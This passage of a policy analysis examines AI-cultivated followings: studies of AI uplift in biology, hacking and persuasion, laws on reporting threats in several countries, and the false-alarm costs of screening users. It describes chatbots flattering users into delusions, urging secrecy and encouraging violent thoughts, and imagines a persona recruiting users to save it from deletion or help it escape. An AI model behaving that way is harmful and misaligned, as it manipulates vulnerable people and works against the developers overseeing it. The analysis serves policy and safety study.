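Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense for work that depends on the hands and eyes, since a video can show what healthy cells look like. Many people also used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to one.

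*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a very different result for biology problems solved on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better still when working alone, which means the novices were holding them back. That matters little if a model can finish the task by itself, but a great deal if the task requires a person to do laboratory work.

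Better models and better ways of using them could change the laboratory result. Some of the failures in the trial came from wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, and better models should make fewer such mistakes. GPT-5 was released when the trial was well under way, and several generations of models have followed. People are also getting better at asking models for help, and developers could build tools that guide a novice step by step or connect a model to automated equipment. Novices' manual skills will improve more slowly. Until someone repeats the trial with current models, an official should treat it as evidence about the summer of 2025.

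### Persuasion

A following also needs recruits, and officials might look for a gifted speaker who wins them over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared their topics and could win cash bonuses. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a political position, AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

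AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. In a written argument, a follower who argues poorly but has a chatbot could therefore beat a talented one who doesn't.

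Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In that study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from it.

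Winning a committed follower takes much more than changing someone's opinion, and it may take different techniques. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign with their name and email address. But presenting facts about the issue, the most effective technique for changing opinions, was the least effective at getting people to sign.

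The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This is the more worrying part of the finding for a following, because its members already agree with one another. A chatbot may be better at getting believers to act than at converting strangers.

But signing a petition takes almost no effort. The first experiment included a more tedious test, in which people could click a screen up to 100 times to raise more money. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when one petition on child poverty was excluded. In the canvassing study, AI also raised more for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but people were giving away part of a £1 bonus. When the researchers offered them a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no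 remaining effect.

These experiments probably overestimate what a chatbot can do to strangers, who would seldom have a 14-minute political conversation with one unless someone paid them. But they could badly underestimate the effect on people already in a following. A believer may talk to a persona every night for months, so the effect has no time to fade, and the mathematical model of delusional spiralling suggests how certainty could build up over many rounds. Nobody has measured this experimentally.

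### What members' skills still reveal

The three kinds of evidence that officials usually rely on no longer have the same value in every field.

| What officials know | Hacking | Laboratory biology | Recruiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members have little relevant education | Weak reassurance if they have a capable model without safeguards | Fairly good reassurance, on 2025 evidence | Weak reassurance, since AI can supply the arguments |
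| Members have little money | Weak reassurance, since an attempt may cost a few hundred dollars | Good reassurance, since equipment and materials cost far more | Weak reassurance |
| Earlier attempts failed | Weak reassurance once a better model is available | Some reassurance, since poor technique may persist | Some reassurance, if the problem was that nobody was listening |

A group's past failure has lost the most value as evidence of what it can do now. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and never got through Zero Energy, although AISI thinks it might have with more time or different instructions. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra got through every time. A group with unrestricted access to both could have failed in August and succeeded in November without recruiting anyone or learning anything. When police record a failed attempt, they should therefore note which model the group used and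 when. Someone should reopen the file when the group could plausibly get a much better model.

An average also misdescribes a group's abilities, because one skilled member can be enough, as one competent chemist was for Aum. Hong and colleagues tested novices, but a trained member could judge a model's answers far better than they could. Suppose one adult in 1,000 has the relevant training (an invented figure). A following of 200 people drawn at random would then have about an 18% chance of including at least one trained person, and looking at the typical member would not reveal them.

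These tests don't justify treating every group with a chatbot as highly capable. If almost anyone can buy the same hacking skill, having it no longer distinguishes a dangerous group from a harmless one. Officials would learn more from what the members intend, whom they have chosen as a target, which model they can use, and what they would need that a model can't provide.

### Organisation, materials and nerve

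A sceptic could reply that small groups seldom fail for lack of knowledge alone. They quarrel, can't get supplies, talk too much or lose their nerve, and a chatbot solves none of these problems. The biology trial supports this view more strongly than its headline figures suggest, because Hong and colleagues spared participants from having to find a building, buy equipment or acquire materials without arousing suspicion. About 95% of those with AI still failed to complete the core tasks, which were simpler than a real project.

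More people trying could partly make up for each person's low chance of success. If 20 followers each had an independent 5.2% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 66%. But they would need 20 places in a stocked laboratory for eight weeks, which a scattered online following doesn't have.

Forecasters also seem to think that skill is only part of the problem. They predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future version of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. One simple way to get that result is to assume that a quarter of today's risk rises in step with novices' skill and the rest stays the same (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). The forecasts are guesses about a very rare event.

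The sceptic's case is much weaker for hacking. The work needs no controlled materials, and someone using a model that runs for 15 hours without help doesn't need a team to divide up the tasks or keep a secret. Hacking may also take less nerve, since the person who starts it never has to face a victim. Even if most of a following of forty were hesitant, one willing member could be enough. That person would still have to choose a target, obtain a model that would comply and avoid a live security team, and AISI tested none of those steps.

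The least certain question is how far a chatbot can give people the nerve to act. The persuasion experiments tested nothing beyond signatures and small donations. Moore and colleagues found chat logs in which a chatbot encouraged a user's violent thoughts, but they couldn't tell how much difference the encouragement made. Officials should be slow to assume that a group whose members have always seemed timid will never act, particularly if they can read only the members' public posts.

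## Which laws would make someone responsible

A technology company in the United States must report any child abuse images it finds on its service. If it finds a user's plan to murder someone, it may tell the police but doesn't have to. The European Union requires some companies to report suspected threats to life. But none of the main online safety or AI laws in the EU, Britain, Canada or the United States requires anyone to notice that several users of a chatbot have become a group.

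### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the EU's executive designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and Reddit a very large online platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The extra duties apply by January 2027. The main one is a systemic risk assessment, a study of the harms that a service's design or use may cause to society. Article 34 sorts these harms into four categories:

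- illegal content
- damage to fundamental rights
- damage to public debate, elections and public security
- damage to public health, to children, or to people's physical and mental well-being, including through gender-based violence

A following whose members lose touch with reality would belong in the last category, and one that turned violent would also belong in the third. It is less clear whether private chats count, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

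*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) sets out an argument that Article 34 covers ChatGPT's chat function. The article applies to risks from a service and its "related systems", and the chat function could be one of those systems. The designation also doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Separating them would be awkward, because a persona can run a web search mid-conversation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ordinary chat interface among the services it covers, alongside search and the catalogue of custom chatbots.

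On the other hand, the law may cover only ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI's published figure of 159.1 million EU users counts only people who use search, and the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages. A believer talking to a persona isn't searching for anything, so OpenAI could study how ChatGPT selects and cites websites and leave out the relationships people form with it. A broader reading seems more sensible because the same model produces both search answers and conversation, but the question is still open.

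Even the broader reading would lead to a general study rather than an investigation of a particular group. Forty dangerous people are unlikely to count as a systemic risk to a union of 450 million, and a company could examine emotional dependence thoroughly without asking whether the dependent users know each other. The public may also have to wait until spring 2028 to see ChatGPT's first assessment. That estimate assumes a timetable similar to that of the first platforms designated under the DSA, which assessed their risks in the summer of 2023 and published the results in November 2024.

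Reddit's designation may be more useful. Nobody disputes that the DSA covers its public forums, where much of spiralism's public activity took place. The DSA also gives researchers a right to publicly accessible data on very large services, and vetted researchers can request more. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to study Google's AI summaries. A university team could use it to look for shared persona files across thousands of accounts, which Lopez had to read by hand.

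### The European duty to report threats

Article 18 of the DSA comes closest to a duty to warn. It applies to hosting services of any size, meaning services that store information for their users. A company that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities in the member state concerned. If it can't identify that state, it can inform the authorities where it is established or Europol. The article doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so its threshold is lower than the one OpenAI has published.

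ChatGPT could count as a hosting service under the DSA because it stores chats, files and custom chatbots for its users. Being a search engine would not by itself make it one. OpenAI also reports on the notices of illegal content that the DSA obliges hosting services to accept. The argument from storage is stronger for a user's threats, which the user wrote, than for the model's replies. Those replies make up much of a chat, and one could object that no user asked OpenAI to store them.

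The bigger limitation is that a company has to act only on what it already knows. The DSA forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. If software flags a message and nobody reads it, a lawyer could argue that the company was never aware of it. The duty to act also depends on a suspected crime, so people on a server who share a mystical text and rent computers together would not trigger it.

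In 2025, OpenAI received no orders under the DSA from member states' authorities to remove content or provide information. European police may have used other procedures, but such orders had evidently not become routine.

### Rules against manipulation

The EU's AI Act regulates the chatbot itself. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort the behaviour of a person or a group, where this is likely to cause significant harm. The distortion must lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It does not have to be intended, so a company could break the ban without meaning any harm. A persona that tells users to keep secrets from their families and give up their savings could plausibly fall under the ban.

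The main obstacle is the word "purposefully". Nobody appears to have planned for GPT-4o to flatter people into delusions. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, which supports the argument that the law covers such cases. But a regulator would still have to show that manipulation led to the harmful decision, rather than the user's own enthusiasm or another believer. The studies of chat logs show that chatbots and users influence each other, but they don't prove what caused a particular person's decision. A successful prosecution would punish the company for its product but wouldn't require anyone to find the other members of the following.

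A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: help with mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or important decision-makers, and it mentions long conversations as a particular concern. The wave of spiral personas in 2025 might count as a large population, but a following of 200 would not. Signatories must also report serious incidents, such as a death connected with their model, but they don't have to report a following that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

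### What British law leaves out

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly regulates search engines and services on which users can encounter each other's content. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the act covers chatbot characters that one user makes and others can talk to, as well as chatbots that search several websites. The act also has rules for services that generate pornography. A companion app that did none of these things and only talked to one person at a time was outside the act.

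In February 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the act's rules on illegal content. This would close an obvious gap, but a conversation can do a lot of harm without being illegal. It is not a crime, for example, for a persona to tell a woman that it has chosen her, that her friends don't understand and that she should leave her job.

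Controlling or coercive behaviour has been an offence in England and Wales since 2015, but only between partners or relatives, so the offence doesn't cover much of what happens inside a high-demand group. A husband who cuts his wife off from her friends and takes her wages can go to prison for up to five years. The offence doesn't apply to members of a chat server who persuade a stranger to send them her wages and stop seeing her friends, although fraud or harassment law might.

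British law covers private group chats on regulated services, at least for illegal content. But the Online Safety Act's reporting duty applies to child sexual abuse, and the Act has no equivalent duty for threats to life.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada has gone furthest in drafting rules for chatbots, partly because of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June, but it isn't law yet. By 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026). The Senate also has to pass the bill.

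The bill covers chatbots that the public in Canada can reach through a website or app and that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. The bill's examples are friendship, romance and therapy. Only services above a certain number of users would be regulated automatically, and the government has not yet chosen that number. The government could also add a smaller service that posed a significant risk. The bill would not cover an open-weight model running on someone's own computer.

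Companies would have a duty to act responsibly, which the bill breaks down into specific measures:

| What a chatbot company would have to do | How far this would reach a following |
|---|---|
| Reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content, including content that incites violence or recruits for terrorism | Covers a persona that calls for an attack or for money to pay for one, but not one that asks for help with a lawful project |
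| Interrupt the chat if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff | Covers only members who state their intention |
| Reduce the risk that the chatbot manipulates users into an attachment that may lead them to withdraw socially or disconnect from reality | Covers many spiral personas |
| Let users flag failures, and provide a person to receive their concerns | Useful mainly once a member has doubts |
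| Submit a digital safety plan, and publish a version of it | Shows how the company handles police referrals |

The rule on attachment describes spiral personas surprisingly well, but it fits a following less well. Someone who joins a server of fellow believers may have more company than before, so she hasn't clearly withdrawn from society. The regulator would instead have to argue that she had lost touch with reality, which is an uncomfortable judgment for a state body to make about a belief that other people share.

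A new Digital Safety Commission would have to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP. The test is "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that an individual will kill or seriously injure another person. Like the European duty, this doesn't require an imminent attack. It also doesn't obviously rule out combining evidence from several accounts, so the commission could tell companies to check whether a worrying user shares a plan with others. As the bill stands, though, it says companies "should" notify the police, not that they "must". They would only have to describe their criteria for doing so. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds the words "if any", so a company without criteria could apparently comply by saying it has none.

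The safety plans would still improve on what companies now publish voluntarily. Each plan would state how many times the company notified police and which agencies it notified. The company would report the circumstances only to the commission, because publishing them could harm an investigation.

Several other provisions limit how much anyone could learn about a group. Companies would not have to search for harmful content. The duties on social media exclude private messaging, so many invitation-only groups would probably fall outside the bill. A social media company that removes content inciting violence would have to keep it for a year, but the part of the bill on chatbots has no such requirement. Accredited researchers could ask for some company data, but the inventories they choose from leave out the content of chats.

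The bill would let anyone in Canada, including families and former believers, write to the commission about a chatbot's harmful behaviour. A company's employees could do so in confidence. If ten families independently named the same persona, the commission would have all ten letters, but the bill doesn't require it to compare them.

### Rights and delays in Canada

The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a Charter Statement tabled on 19 October, identifies the rights at stake under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of its constitution. They are freedom of expression, liberty, protection against unreasonable searches, the rights of people charged with offences, and equality. Protection against unreasonable searches matters most here, because a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary.

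A company that reads a chat and chooses to call the police isn't carrying out a search for the state, but that is harder to say when a regulator has told the company which chats to pass on. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue would turn AI companies into intermediaries between users and the police. The article somewhat overstates the legal pressure, because the largest penalties don't apply to the notification guidelines themselves. But a cautious company might still report too much, particularly since OpenAI has been criticized for reporting too little.

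These questions have had little attention. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, found that most of the Charter Statement repeats the one for an earlier bill, C-63, which dealt with social media and had no separate duties for chatbots (Geist 2026, *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill*). Parliament has mostly argued about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. When Geist appeared before the committee, he concentrated on that ban, online hate and the many unsettled details (Geist 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*).

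Much of the bill's effect depends on those details. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 key decisions left to the cabinet or to the commission, which doesn't exist yet. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, supported the bill as a first step but made a similar point in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) reports that an opposition MP, citing the government's own estimates, said the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could issue rules or guidance. Companies may therefore have no official guidance on calling the Canadian police until 2028.

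### American permission

The main US federal rule is an exception to a privacy law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act generally forbids communications companies to give the government the contents of users' messages without legal process, but a company may do so if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury makes it necessary to disclose them without delay. The exception doesn't require companies to disclose anything.

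Congress wrote the act with email and stored files in mind, and it is unsettled whether it covers chatbot companies. If it doesn't, they are even freer to choose. The families suing OpenAI hope that courts will find a duty to warn in ordinary negligence law. California already imposes a similar duty on therapists, who can be liable if they fail to protect someone a patient has threatened, but chatbot makers will point out that a chatbot isn't a licensed therapist.

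State chatbot laws mostly deal with self-harm. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. New York has a similar law. These rules might have helped some of the people in the lawsuits, but they don't require an operator to do anything about a user who threatens someone else.

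Another Californian law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a developer losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 could apply if a model deliberately recruited people to help it escape. It wouldn't apply if people had convinced themselves of an idea and a compliant chatbot had agreed with them, but a developer might be unable to tell the two cases apart until late in the process.

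### Offices that already deal with high-demand groups

France, Belgium and Japan have public bodies whose job includes looking at a group as a whole.

| | France | Belgium | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | MIVILUDES, an interministerial office set up in 2002 | An information and advice centre under a law of 1998 | The Public Security Intelligence Agency, under a law of 1999 |
| Which groups | Any that use pressure to subjugate people and harm them | Philosophical or religious groups that break the law, harm people or violate human dignity | Groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder |
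| Powers | Takes reports, advises, and alerts prosecutors | Informs and advises | Inspects premises and requires lists of members and assets |
| Workload | 4,571 reports and queries in 2024 | Hundreds of queries a year | Three successors to Aum, with about 1,600 members |

An AI-cultivated following would fit the French and Belgian definitions fairly well, since neither requires a leader or a compound. MIVILUDES receives letters from relatives before anyone has committed a crime. Because all the letters go to one office, a MIVILUDES analyst would be more likely than a local police officer to notice if several families in Lyon and Lille described the same persona. But the office receives about 18 reports and queries per working day, on subjects ranging from fake healers to evangelical churches, and the total reflects public worry rather than confirmed abuse.

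A French law of May 2024 also created an offence of placing or keeping a person in a state of psychological or physical subjection through serious or repeated pressure, if this gravely damages their health or leads them to harm themselves. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €375,000, and more in aggravated cases. A chatbot can't stand trial, so prosecutors would need to charge a human member who had applied the pressure, or a company on whose behalf someone had done so.

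Critics see these measures as a danger to religious freedom. France's highest administrative court, advising on the draft law, objected that another part, which punishes people who urge patients to abandon medical treatment, could restrict legitimate debate. Parliament narrowed that part before passing the law. A French parliamentary report listed more than 170 groups as sects in 1995, and in 2005 the prime minister told officials to stop relying on the list. In Belgium, a Brussels court found in 2022 that the centre had been at fault in a report on Jehovah's Witnesses. An office that has to be careful about naming established religions will probably be just as careful about naming a belief system that has no physical location.

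Japan's agency has much stronger powers but can use them only after a massacre. Even so, the groups under surveillance have challenged the surveillance. One of them, Hikari no Wa, persuaded a Tokyo court in 2017 that it had broken with Aum's teachings, but lost on appeal in 2019. The surveillance can continue only if an official commission renews it every three years. This system works well for preventing a second attack by people who have already carried one out, but it doesn't help with a new group.

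Britain and Canada leave this work largely to charities. Inform, founded by a sociologist in 1988, answers questions about new religions in Britain, and Info-Cult does similar work in Montreal. Both could recognise a following, but neither has the power to demand records or a legal duty to investigate.

### A case across four countries

Imagine a chatbot made by a company in California. One of its personas tells a student in Leeds and a retired engineer in Halifax, Nova Scotia, that the company is about to delete it. They meet on a chat server that a man in Leipzig runs on a rented machine, using free software. As of December 2026, the law would apply roughly like this:

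| What happens | Who can see it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| The persona urges both users to join the server | The developer | Nobody |
| Sixty members edit the persona's file and raise €9,000 to "move" it | The administrator, and banks in part | Nobody, unless a bank suspects a crime |
| The student tells the chatbot she would burn down a data centre in Frankfurt even if the guards died | The developer, if its software flags the message | Perhaps the developer, under EU law |
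| The engineer asks the chatbot about night trains and security shifts | The developer | Nobody |
| The two post a date and a plan on the server | The administrator and other members | The administrator, and any member in Germany who reads it |
| The student's mother finds the plan on a laptop | The mother | Perhaps the mother, under British terrorism law |
| Police in Leeds, Halifax and Frankfurt each receive a report | Each force has its own report | Nobody has to put the reports together |

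The student's threat is the best chance to stop the plan early. American law allows the developer to report it. The emergency exception defines the government as American federal and state bodies, so the developer would probably go to the FBI, as OpenAI did in the case of the Brazilian farmer, and rely on the FBI to tell Germany. Article 18 of the DSA would require the developer to report the threat directly to the German authorities if the chatbot is a hosting service. The developer's lawyers could dispute that it is one, and add that the student uses the service from Britain, outside the EU, but they would have to settle these questions before the date on the server.

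Bill C-34 would change little here even if it were in force. The student isn't in Canada. The engineer is, but he has asked only about trains and shifts, so the chatbot wouldn't have to interrupt him. The bill's most useful contribution would be its rule against manipulative attachment, which might have made the persona less persuasive.

The man in Leipzig has the clearest duty. Under German criminal law, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder or serious arson while there is still time to prevent it, and fails to warn the authorities or the intended victim, faces up to five years in prison. The DSA might also apply to him if his server counts as a commercial service, which is doubtful for a hobby whose costs the members share. He is also the person most likely to share the group's beliefs. The company that rents him the machine is also a hosting service, but it doesn't normally read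 what its customers store.

The mother's legal duty is less certain. In Britain it is an offence to withhold information that one knows or believes could help prevent an act of terrorism. An attack counts as terrorism only if it is meant to influence a government or intimidate the public, and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A fire meant only to rescue an AI might not qualify. Most parents would probably call the police anyway, but she might first spend a week trying to talk her daughter out of it.

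Once the British, Canadian and German police have their reports, the law lets them share intelligence, and treaties let them request evidence from abroad. A protocol to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, is meant to speed this up. The protocol is controversial in Canada, where a submission on another bill by Citizen Lab, a research group, and CCLA, a civil liberties association, includes a chapter on foreign police access to Canadian data (Citizen Lab and CCLA, 2026). But an officer needs a reason to ask before using any of these procedures. The officer in Halifax has a report from the engineer's sister about a man who has become obsessed with a chatbot and bought a plane ticket, and may not know that Leeds is involved.

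If the administrator lived in Denver instead of Leipzig, even the clearest duty in the table probably wouldn't apply, because American law doesn't generally require a bystander to report a crime that others are planning.

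## False alarms and the cost to civil liberties

If a law made companies search for dangerous followings, most of the people they flagged would be harmless, even with excellent software, because dangerous followings are so rare. The share of alarms that turn out to be real cases, called the positive predictive value, depends on the quality of the test and on the base rate, which is how common something is in the population searched. When the base rate is very low, a filter can recognise nearly every dangerous person and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm.

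### A billion users and a hundred followers

In this illustrative example, a chatbot has one billion users, 100 of whom belong to a dangerous following. A filter catches 99% of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which gives 99 true alarms and about a million false ones. Reviewers then read every flagged account. They keep 95% of the true cases and wrongly keep 1% of the others, which leaves about 94 true cases and 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the people on the final list are dangerous. At ten minutes an account, the reading would occupy about 100 staff for a year.

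The filter is 990 times as likely to flag a dangerous user as a harmless one (99% against 0.1%), and the reviewers are 95 times as likely to keep a dangerous user flagged. Together they raise the odds that a flagged user is dangerous by a factor of about 94,000. But those odds started at one in ten million, so only about 1% of the users still flagged after review are dangerous.

Searching for groups instead of individuals has the same problem. Suppose five of 100,000 online communities are dangerous, and a checklist flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the rest. It would flag four dangerous communities and about 5,000 harmless ones.

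Real error rates could easily be worse. The AI tool that Moore and colleagues used on chat logs reported matches in about 12% of the random messages where most human raters had found none. The true base rate is also unknown. If none of the billion users belonged to a dangerous following, the reviewers would still end up with 10,000 names and might not realise that all of them were mistakes.

### Which improvement helps most

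| Change to the example of a billion users | True cases left | False cases left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 94 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The filter and reviewers never miss a dangerous user | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| The filter wrongly flags a tenth as many people | 94 | 1,000 | 8.6% |
| A second, independent review as good as the first | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| The company searches only a million people, who include half the following | 47 | 10 | 82% |

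Catching every dangerous user makes almost no difference, because false alarms still far outnumber true ones. Narrowing the search helps most, because it removes 99.9% of the harmless users before the software can wrongly flag them, although it also misses half of the real cases. A company might, for example, search only accounts that share a long text with someone who has made a serious threat.

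The 82% figure is probably too optimistic, since harmless people in the narrower population would resemble the dangerous ones more closely. If the filter wrongly flagged 2% of these harmless people, only about 19% of the final cases would be real, which is still 20 times better than searching everyone. The second review helps this much only if it uses different evidence, because another person reading the same transcript will tend to make the same mistake as the first.

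A group is easier to catch than a lone attacker if investigators can trace one member to the others, because they then don't need to catch 94 out of 100. If the chances are independent, a filter with only a 5% chance of flagging each member has a better than 99% chance of flagging at least one of the 100. A company could therefore use a very strict filter, even though it would miss most members. This would fail if the whole following had moved to open-weight models, or if investigators couldn't trace any contact between its members.

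### What Prevent's referrals led to

Prevent, the British programme to which teachers referred the Southport attacker three times, relies on people worried about someone they have met. It received 10,293 referrals between October 2024 and September 2025, 39% more than the year before, according to Rennolds (2026), in *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*. Local panels discussed 2,159 of these cases and adopted 1,810, or 18% of all referrals. ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025* adds that 56% of the people in adopted cases agreed to receive support, which is roughly one referral in ten.

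The longer record is similar. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026) reports more than 66,000 referrals since 2015 and over 5,700 people who consented to support.

Amnesty International UK calls Prevent ineffective and discriminatory, citing the 80% of referrals that Channel did not consider in need of intervention. Those referrals were not necessarily mistakes. The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) shows that in the year to March 2025, 6,999 referrals ended before a panel discussion, and officials directed 4,363 of those people to other services, such as schools and the health service. Some rejections are also errors, as Southport showed.

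Adoption does not confirm that someone was dangerous, because panels adopt some cases only to find out whether there is a risk. The share of referrals that concern a future attacker must be far below 18%. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found evidence that support helps those who receive it, but described it as inherently difficult to prove that the programme reduces terrorism.

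Followers of a persona would probably fall into the category that Prevent officials handle least confidently, referrals with no identified ideology. In the year to March 2025, panels adopted only 4% of these referrals, compared with about 34% of those over extreme right-wing views. Officers' overreliance on ideology may explain some of that gap. England's Children's Commissioner also reports that when officials closed cases referred by schools and colleges, at least 65% went back to education settings.

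### The New York unit that mapped Muslims

The New York Police Department tried something closer to screening a whole population. It monitored Muslims in the city and nearby states from 2001 to 2014, and its secret Demographics Unit gathered information on 28 "ancestries of interest", according to the Bridge Initiative's *Factsheet*. Plain-clothes officers listened to conversations in cafés, and the department catalogued mosques and tracked Muslims who adopted Americanised surnames.

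Thomas Galati, who commanded the department's Intelligence Division, testified in June 2012 that the unit's information had not started a single investigation. CBS News' *NYPD*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying, "I never made a lead from rhetoric that came from a Demographics report". One case from before he took over in 2006 was disputed. Mitchell Silber, a former senior analyst, said the unit had supplied the tip that led to the conviction of a man who plotted to bomb a subway station, but Galati could find no evidence of this. Emptywheel's *NYPD's Spying Program* quotes a transcript in which Galati recalled indications that someone had visited a place that later came under investigation, but could not definitively credit the unit.

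Even if Silber was right, one case is a small result for so much surveillance. Galati still thought the unit was important because it could tell the police where a suspect from a particular country might feel comfortable. His testimony about leads doesn't disprove that. But the police had hoped for an early warning system, and a list of cafés is much less useful.

Much of the failure came from the choice of signs. Galati considered it useful to know where people spoke Urdu, a language with about 75 million speakers in Pakistan and India. If a sign is equally common among harmless and dangerous people, finding it does not change the odds that someone is dangerous. Words such as "recursion" would have the same weakness in a search for dangerous spiralists, since harmless spiralists use them too.

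FBI officials in New Jersey said that the department's surveillance there had also damaged the bureau's partnerships with Muslims and jeopardised national security. A coalition of civil liberties groups, including the legal organisation AALDEF, reported that imams hesitated when advising their congregants and that people avoided looking overtly Muslim (AALDEF, 2013). The research included 57 interviews (The Nation, *NYPD Surveillance of Muslims Has Created a Climate of Fear*), too few to show how common these reactions were. The FBI's complaint is stronger evidence because it came from another agency trying to prevent terrorism.

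### Do checklists of cult traits work?

Psychologists have built questionnaires from some traits of cults, which might seem a better guide than ethnicity. For *The Group Psychological Abuse Scale* (Chambers, Langone and colleagues, 1994), 308 former members of 101 groups rated how well 112 statements described their group. The researchers kept 28 statements, each scored from 1 to 5, about compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. They did not include ordinary groups for comparison, and they acknowledged that no authoritative criteria existed for identifying a cult. Most of the respondents had already contacted organisations that warn people about cults.

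Later results were encouraging but limited. Former members of a church that many people call a cult gave it much higher scores than former members of a mainstream student fellowship gave theirs. *Group Psychological Abuse Perpetration* reports that a newer scale was very good at distinguishing 946 victims of abuse from 534 other former members. The test in *Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale* was weaker because all 138 participants already considered themselves former members of abusive groups.

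These scales seem reasonably good at measuring how a group treated people who have left it. None of the three studies tested whether a high score predicts an attack on outsiders. Only one of the 28 statements in the 1994 scale is about violence towards outsiders, so embracing such violence adds at most four points to a group's score, which can range from 28 to 140. A monastery could gain more points from the statements about living together, serving leaders and restricting intimacy. Members of an online following live apart, so the group could score low on several of these statements while planning a murder.

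### The case against screening

Most signs of a high-demand group are lawful. Many churches ask for devotion and sacrifice, and their members pray to a being outsiders can't hear. Software that searches for such signs would make people suspects because of their beliefs, as critics say happened when American banks searched payments for political words. The benefit of such searches is still speculative, since nobody has publicly attributed a collective attack to an AI-cultivated following. The 10,000 innocent people on the reviewers' list would be harmed even if no such attack was ever going to happen.

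Minority religions would probably suffer a disproportionate share of the errors. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 communities are small, intense religious groups, and the checklist wrongly flags half of them but only 4% of the others. These groups would be 2% of all communities but receive about 20% of the false alarms. People with diagnosed or suspected autism are also heavily overrepresented in referrals to Prevent. They account for 18% of the latest referrals, according to Rights & Security International's *More autistic people referred to Prevent, new Home Office statistics indicate*. Some may be especially vulnerable to recruitment, but teachers and others may also mistake an intense interest for a dangerous one.

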